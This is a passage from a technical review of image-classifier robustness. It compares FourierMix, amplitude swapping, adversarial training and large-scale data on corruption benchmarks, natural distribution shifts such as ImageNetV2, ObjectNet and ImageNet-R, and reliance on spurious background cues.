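2. Multiply each wave's amplitude by a random factor close to 1, and shift its phase by a small random amount.
3. Transform the result back into an image, and blend it with a copy of the original that has undergone a random geometric change.
4. Make several such blends, and mix them with the original image in random proportions.

Gaussian noise mostly affects the weak high frequencies. FourierMix instead changes each amplitude in proportion to its size, so the relative change is as large for strong low frequencies as for weak high ones.

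The full method also penalises inconsistent predictions, as AugMix can. One level of the penalty compares copies with different noise, and the other compares different FourierMix versions. The table separates the effect of the penalty from that of the new images on CIFAR-10.

| Average certified radius | Clean | High-frequency corruptions | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
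| Gaussian noise, simple penalty | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| FourierMix, no penalty | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.326 |
| FourierMix, simple penalty | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.375 |
| FourierMix, two-level penalty | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |

Most of the improvement comes from the penalty. Adding a simple penalty to Gaussian training raises the average radius over all 15 corruptions from 0.363 to 0.439, and the complete method reaches 0.460. The new images also help on low-frequency corruptions, as they should. When both methods use a simple penalty, FourierMix has a larger radius than Gaussian training on these corruptions and a slightly smaller one on high-frequency corruptions.

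Even with the complete method, the radius is 28% smaller on low-frequency corruptions than on clean images. With Gaussian training alone, it is 35% smaller. On ImageNet, FourierMix with a simple penalty has an average radius of 0.399, barely above the 0.395 for Gaussian training.

Sun and colleagues also tested AutoAugment in smoothed classifiers. Without a penalty, it did slightly better than Gaussian training alone on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 against 0.363) but slightly worse on a newer set of ten different corruptions (0.304 against 0.314). They attribute this partly to a large overlap between AutoAugment's transformations and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Yin and colleagues had removed the most obvious overlap, but the remaining overlap could still explain some of AutoAugment's advantage in their results.

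To check for such effects, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called CIFAR-10-F, whose 192 test sets add noise centred on different frequencies. FourierMix did better than the other methods across the whole range, beating AugMix with the same two-level penalty by an average of 11.8%. The benchmark is useful for finding frequencies at which a classifier is weak, but its results call for caution because the fog-noise experiment showed that a network can become more robust to low-frequency noise while getting worse on fog.

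### Amplitude and phase

Tan and colleagues compare amplitude and phase rather than high and low frequencies. People recognise objects mainly from the phase, while convolutional networks seem to depend more on the amplitude. In an example they cite from Chen and colleagues (2021), an image combined the phase of a revolver with the amplitude of a jigsaw puzzle, and a network labelled it a jigsaw puzzle.

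This led Chen and colleagues to a training method that combines the phase of one training image with the amplitude of another. Tan and colleagues' variant takes the amplitude from an adversarial version of the same image:

1. Attack a clean image to get an adversarial one.
2. Take the Fourier transform of both.
3. Combine the amplitude of the adversarial image with the phase of the clean one, and transform the result back into an image.
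4. Train on these images together with clean ones.

The table shows their results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using PGD with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 for the attacks. The corruption scores are averages over the five severities.

| Accuracy, in % | Clean | Corrupted | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 94.1 | 85.4 | 0.2 |
| Amplitude from another image | 94.3 | 89.1 | 0.3 |
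| Clean and adversarial images | 83.8 | 81.7 | 46.2 |
| Clean and adversarial-amplitude images | 88.5 | 85.2 | 42.6 |

Compared with training on full adversarial images, the amplitude swap gains 3.5 points on corrupted images and loses 3.6 under attack. Tan and colleagues say it also improves robustness to corruptions over ordinary training, but in this experiment it does so only at the two highest severities, and its average across severities is slightly lower than that of ordinary training.

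Chen and colleagues' method gives the highest accuracy on corrupted images but almost no accuracy under attack, which fits the view that the two kinds of robustness are separate. However, the attack is strong and could hide a small gain in adversarial robustness. Under a weaker L2 attack of radius 0.5, the same network scored 7.0%, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary network.

Tan and colleagues' scores are hard to compare with those in other papers, because their ordinary network does 8 to 11 points better on CIFAR-10-C than those of Yin and colleagues and Kireev and colleagues. They also average over all the corruptions, so their results don't show whether the amplitude swap prevents the losses on fog and contrast.

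## Does either kind of robustness carry over to new photographs?

Classifiers are mostly used on new photographs, not on the edited ones that corruption benchmarks and attacks produce. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to edits mostly doesn't help on new photographs. It does help when the new photographs differ from the old ones in roughly the way the edits did, for example when they are blurred or when a video frame changes slightly.

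Their collection contains 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training, 86 with some method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. (The three groups add up to 194, not 204.)

### Controlling for clean accuracy

Suppose network A has 80% accuracy on the standard test images and 75% on new photographs, while network B has 90% and 76%. B labels more of the new photographs correctly, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, while A's falls by only five. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. Networks that are more accurate on the standard images usually do better on new photographs even without any special robustness, so B's one-point lead is little evidence that it is more robust.

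To remove this effect, they compare each network with ordinary networks that have the same clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a network f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test images, acc₂ is accuracy on the new photographs, and β(x) is the accuracy on the new photographs expected from an ordinary network with clean accuracy x. β comes from converting all accuracies to log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), and fitting a straight line to the ordinary networks. If ordinary networks with 80% and 90% clean accuracy typically scored 69% and 79% on the new photographs (invented figures), A would have an effective robustness of +6 points and B of −3.

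The earlier comparisons on ImageNet-C subtracted or divided the two accuracies. Subtracting assumes that a shift lowers every network's accuracy by the same number of points, and dividing assumes that it lowers it by the same proportion. Fitting β avoids both assumptions but requires many ordinary networks.

A method can also raise ρ without being any use, by lowering clean accuracy a lot and accuracy on new photographs a little less. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a network f′ that uses the method with the same network f without it:

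τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

### Accuracy on seven natural shifts

Four of the seven shifts come from collecting images differently: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two more use the same videos but test stability. The network labels a frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that people judge to be similar, and a mistake on any of them counts as a failure. The last shift, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

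People reviewed the labels in all these sets, and earlier work found that people label ImageNetV2 images about as accurately as the original test images. An ideal classifier should therefore lose little accuracy on the new photographs.

All the networks lose accuracy on new photographs, and their clean accuracy predicts how accurate they will be on them. A line fitted to the two accuracies explains almost all the variation between ordinary networks on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 83% on the YTBB-Robust frames. A newer architecture helps with new photographs only about as much as its higher clean accuracy would suggest.

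ImageNet-A behaves differently because its creators used a ResNet-50 to select the images. Networks with lower clean accuracy than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The set is therefore hard mainly for networks like that ResNet-50, and robustness methods make little difference.

The two accuracies are usually closely linked, but *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports exceptions in which networks with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

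### What robustness methods add

The table shows some of the networks that Taori and colleagues tested. The corruption column gives average accuracy over 38 corruption tests. The attack column gives average accuracy over four fairly weak PGD attacks, with L-infinity radii of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and L2 radii of 0.1 and 0.5. The last column gives effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in percentage points.

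| Network and training | Clean, in % | Corruptions, in % | Attacks, in % | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | 21.2 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | 33.7 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (L-infinity, 4/255) | 62.4 | 32.4 | 60 | 0.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 79.3 | 49.7 | 25.4 | −0.3 |
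| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9 | 65.6 | – | 0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 82.7 | 60.8 | 30.1 | 1.6 |

DeepAugment and AugMix raise the ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by 17 points but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by less than one point. Adversarial training nearly triples the network's accuracy under attack and raises its effective robustness by about 1.3 points. Even these small gains may not be real, because effective robustness ranges from −0.8 to 0.3 among the several ordinary ResNet-50s in the collection. The adversarially trained network also has a clean accuracy 14 points lower than the ordinary one, so it labels far fewer of the new photographs correctly.

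Noise training doubles accuracy under these weak attacks, in line with Ford and colleagues' argument, but this doesn't seem to help with ImageNetV2 either.

### Corruptions and attacks as predictors

Even if a method fails on average, robustness to edits could still predict which networks do well on new photographs. To test this, Taori and colleagues correlated networks' effective robustness on edited images with their effective robustness on each natural shift, leaving out the ordinary networks.

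| Correlation with effective robustness on | Corruptions | Lp attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Robustness to corruptions predicts accuracy poorly on ImageNetV2 and hardly at all on ObjectNet. It predicts accuracy moderately well on video frames, possibly because they contain more of the blur and compression that corruption benchmarks imitate, though Taori and colleagues do not establish the cause. Training on JPEG-compressed images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on single YTBB-Robust frames by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0.

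Robustness to some individual corruptions predicts robustness to new photographs better than average robustness across corruptions does. Robustness to brightness changes has a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 with robustness on ObjectNet. Those figures are for the released ImageNet-C files, which have extra JPEG compression. When Taori and colleagues changed the brightness in memory, without that compression, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.11.

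A correlation also doesn't mean that training on a corruption will help. One network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1% of accuracy on such images, while an ordinary network lost 12%. On videos, the first network lost 18% between a frame and the nearby frame it handled worst, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

Robustness to attacks has no useful correlation with accuracy on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. It correlates strongly with performance on the worst neighbouring frame, which makes sense because that test also measures whether any small change to an image makes the network fail. Robustness to fog and contrast correlates negatively with performance on this test, at about −0.5 to −0.6, probably because adversarially trained networks do well on neighbouring frames and badly on fog and contrast.

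### Small changes between video frames

Adversarial training does best on shifts between neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy than expected when they are tested on the hardest neighbour of a frame instead of the frame itself. Across all these networks, effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

The adversarially trained networks are still not better at labelling videos. For the ResNet-50s, which can be compared directly with the ordinary network, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Their effective robustness was also lower, at 4.3 and 3.9. Adversarial training made the labels more stable, but the networks made so many more mistakes to begin with that an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the worst frames.

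Only one network, a very large EfficientNet, had both high accuracy and clear effective robustness on the two tests. Its training data included 300 million additional images labelled by an earlier network. Its effective robustness was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

### Real blur and artistic renditions

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) objected that existing test sets lack variety and that some, such as ImageNetV2, change several things at once. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error.

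This is good evidence that simulated blur is a reasonable substitute for real blur. The paper's conclusion that ImageNet-C tracks real corruptions in general goes beyond the experiment, which included no real fog, snow or sensor noise.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives ResNet-50's error on ordinary ImageNet photographs of those classes and on the renditions.

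| Training | Photographs, error in % | Renditions, error in % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
| L-infinity adversarial training, 4/255 | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together reduce error on renditions by more than ten points, with almost no change on photographs. Higher clean accuracy can't explain this, so the gain is real robustness to a natural shift. The adversarially trained network has the highest error on both photographs and renditions. It also has the smallest difference between the two, so it would look like the most robust network in the table if we judged networks only by how much accuracy they lose.

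Adversarial training can do better than this on renditions. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their tests, a larger adversarially trained network with denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it was more accurate on renditions than its ordinary counterpart. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, one trained with AdvProp had the highest accuracy, 57.8%. Renditions keep an object's shape but change its texture. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, which is a plausible reason for the gain.

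Hendrycks and colleagues also tested other shifts, with results much more like those on ObjectNet. They trained networks to recognise types of business from street photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Photographs from an older camera raised the error of an ordinary ResNet-50 only from 27.2% to 28.6%, but shopfronts in France raised it to 56.7%. AugMix, the best method, reduced that to 55.4%, about the same improvement as on the North American shopfronts. In a test with photographs of clothes, gains on shifted images mostly matched gains on familiar ones.

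The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues show that training on edited images can improve robustness to natural shifts in texture and blur. Neither group found a method that helps consistently when the content of the photographs changes, as with French shopfronts or household objects in unusual positions.

They also differ on how much accuracy is lost on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and others that attributes much of the 11 to 14% drop to a statistical bias in how the dataset was assembled, and puts the drop at 3.6% after correction. A smaller drop would leave less accuracy for any robustness method to recover.

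### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Many photographs contain cues that correlate with a label without determining it. Most water birds in a training set have water behind them, and a network that relies on the water will mislabel a duck on a lawn. Researchers call such cues spurious features, as opposed to core features, such as the bird's shape, which do determine the label. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious features.

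They begin with linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and an attacker may change the features by up to ε in some Lp norm. When the features follow a normal distribution, the average squared error under the worst attack is

L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here θ stands for the weights, σ² is the average squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to σ². The attack therefore works like a penalty on large weights, and q, which satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, determines how the penalty measures their size. This size is the Euclidean length of the weights for L2 attacks, their largest absolute value for L1 attacks, and the sum of their absolute values for L-infinity attacks.

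Suppose a core feature has a spurious copy that matches it perfectly in the training data. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each. Both choices give the same predictions without an attack.

| Size of the weights | Core feature only | Half on each | Only a spurious copy three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under L1 attacks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Under L2 attacks | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
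| Under L-infinity attacks | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

L1 and L2 adversarial training favour splitting the weight between a core feature and its spurious copy, because the attacker then has to divide a fixed budget between the two. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so splitting brings no benefit. But if the spurious copy takes values three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight, and L-infinity training also favours using it. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. When they broke the correlation in the test data, models that had used all five features did worse than models restricted to the core ones.

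The theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, but in photographs they can rarely be separated this way. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained on L2 perturbations and ten on L-infinity perturbations, with different radii.

Moayeri and colleagues measured what proportion of their clean accuracy adversarially trained and ordinary networks kept on two other test sets. Both kinds kept about the same proportion on ImageNet-C, which corrupts images but leaves each object in its usual setting. The adversarially trained networks kept a smaller proportion on ObjectNet, which changes backgrounds and viewpoints. They conclude that adversarial training reduces robustness on ObjectNet even after allowing for lost clean accuracy.

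This conclusion depends on measuring robustness as a ratio, which *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) also does. On the log-odds scale that Taori and colleagues use, a shift that takes one network from 76% to 35% would take another from 60% to 20%. The first network's ratio is 46% and the second's is 34%, although both lie on the same line. A less accurate network can therefore have a worse ratio on ObjectNet without relying any more on backgrounds. The correlation of −0.19 between robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ObjectNet has the sign expected from Moayeri and colleagues' claim, but it is weak.

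Their tests with swapped backgrounds are more convincing because they change only the background. One test pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, then onto random backgrounds, and measures the difference in accuracy. Nine of the ten networks with L2 training had a larger difference than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten with L-infinity training did. The ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary one lost 9.7%.

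Another test uses Waterbirds, a set of images in which land and water birds are pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for each network. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones when bird and background didn't match.

There is therefore good evidence that L2 adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, but the evidence for L-infinity training is close to evenly balanced. In both tests, the harm mostly grew with the radius, so the small radii that Kireev and colleagues recommend for corruptions should do much less damage.

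These results seem to contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who trace adversarial examples to predictive patterns that people don't notice. But an attacker can reverse a faint pixel pattern much more easily than a lake. Adversarial training pushes a network towards cues that are hard to change, whether or not they relate to the object. To show this directly, Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class. The more reliable the tint was, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way.

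### When perturbations reduce reliance on spurious cues

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that L-infinity perturbations can also make a classifier rely less on spurious cues. Their analysis makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There are two classes and two features, one core and one spurious. Each feature follows a normal distribution around one of two opposite centres.
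- The core feature always matches the label. The spurious one matches it in a share ζ of the training examples, and in half of the test examples.
- The classifier is linear.
- Training has two stages. A classifier learns from clean data, a single attack on it perturbs every training example once, and a new classifier learns from the perturbed data.

When ζ is moderate, L-infinity perturbations improve accuracy on the balanced test data for a wide range of features. When ζ is very high, they help only if the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one does. If the spurious feature is clearer and ζ is high, both L2 and L-infinity perturbations can do harm. L2 perturbations did not reliably improve accuracy in any setting.

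The exact solution is complicated, but a simple calculation gives the same pattern for L-infinity attacks. A feature's strength is the distance of its centres from zero. A core feature of strength μ₁ points towards the correct label by μ₁ on average. A spurious feature of strength μ₂ does so by only (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because the examples where it doesn't match the label cancel some of those where it does. An L-infinity attack lowers both averages by the same amount, ε, so the smaller average shrinks by a larger proportion. The table uses ε = 0.01, as Wang and colleagues do.

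| Share that match, ζ | Core strength | Spurious strength | Core feature loses | Spurious feature loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

With moderate bias, the spurious feature loses far more of its usefulness than the core feature, so the new classifier relies less on the spurious feature. With strong bias, the outcome depends on which feature is stronger. An L2 attack mostly perturbs whichever feature the classifier already uses most. If that is the core feature, the attack makes it less useful to the classifier.

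Wang and colleagues confirmed the theory on artificial two-dimensional data. Ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave similar results. They didn't test photographs, where it is hard to measure how clearly a background or a bird's shape separates the classes. The perturbations are also tiny compared with the feature strengths of 0.5 to 3 that they considered. Their result is consistent with the mixed results for L-infinity networks on swapped backgrounds, but we can't yet use it to predict which datasets would benefit.

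### Larger and more varied training sets

Training on more data was the only method that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' tests. Training on a billion Instagram images raised the effective robustness of a ResNeXt-101 network on ImageNetV2 from −0.3 to 1.6 points. These gains were small compared with the accuracy lost under the shift. At best, a network trained on 300 million extra images had a drop of 7.5% on ImageNetV2, instead of the expected 8.6%.

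The number of training images doesn't seem to determine effective robustness. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, or on 125 to 500 of its classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change.

Variety is a better explanation, and the evidence for it is clearest on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues report that training on the Instagram images cut a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, while pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K cut a ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Instagram has many pictures of drawings and toys, which the people who assembled ImageNet tried to exclude, so renditions may hardly be a shift for the Instagram network. Simulated corruptions may likewise hardly be a shift for the web-trained models that do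 well on them.

Training on the Instagram images helped much less against attacks than against corruptions. It raised the ResNeXt-101's accuracy on corrupted images from 49.7% to 60.8%, but its accuracy under weak PGD attacks only from 25.4% to 30.1%. The largest network trained on the same images reached 65.5% on corruptions and 24.1% under attack. Web-scale data can therefore make a network much more robust to corruptions and slightly more robust to new photographs, while leaving it almost as easy to attack.

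Models trained on large datasets can also fail when a familiar shift becomes slightly stronger. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) compared models at many degrees of the same shift and found that one model's advantage over another at one degree may disappear at the next. Large pre-trained models had this weakness too, though further training on the shift they were sensitive to made them considerably more robust. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet each measure only one degree of change, so a model that scores well on either may not do as well on photographs slightly further from its training data.
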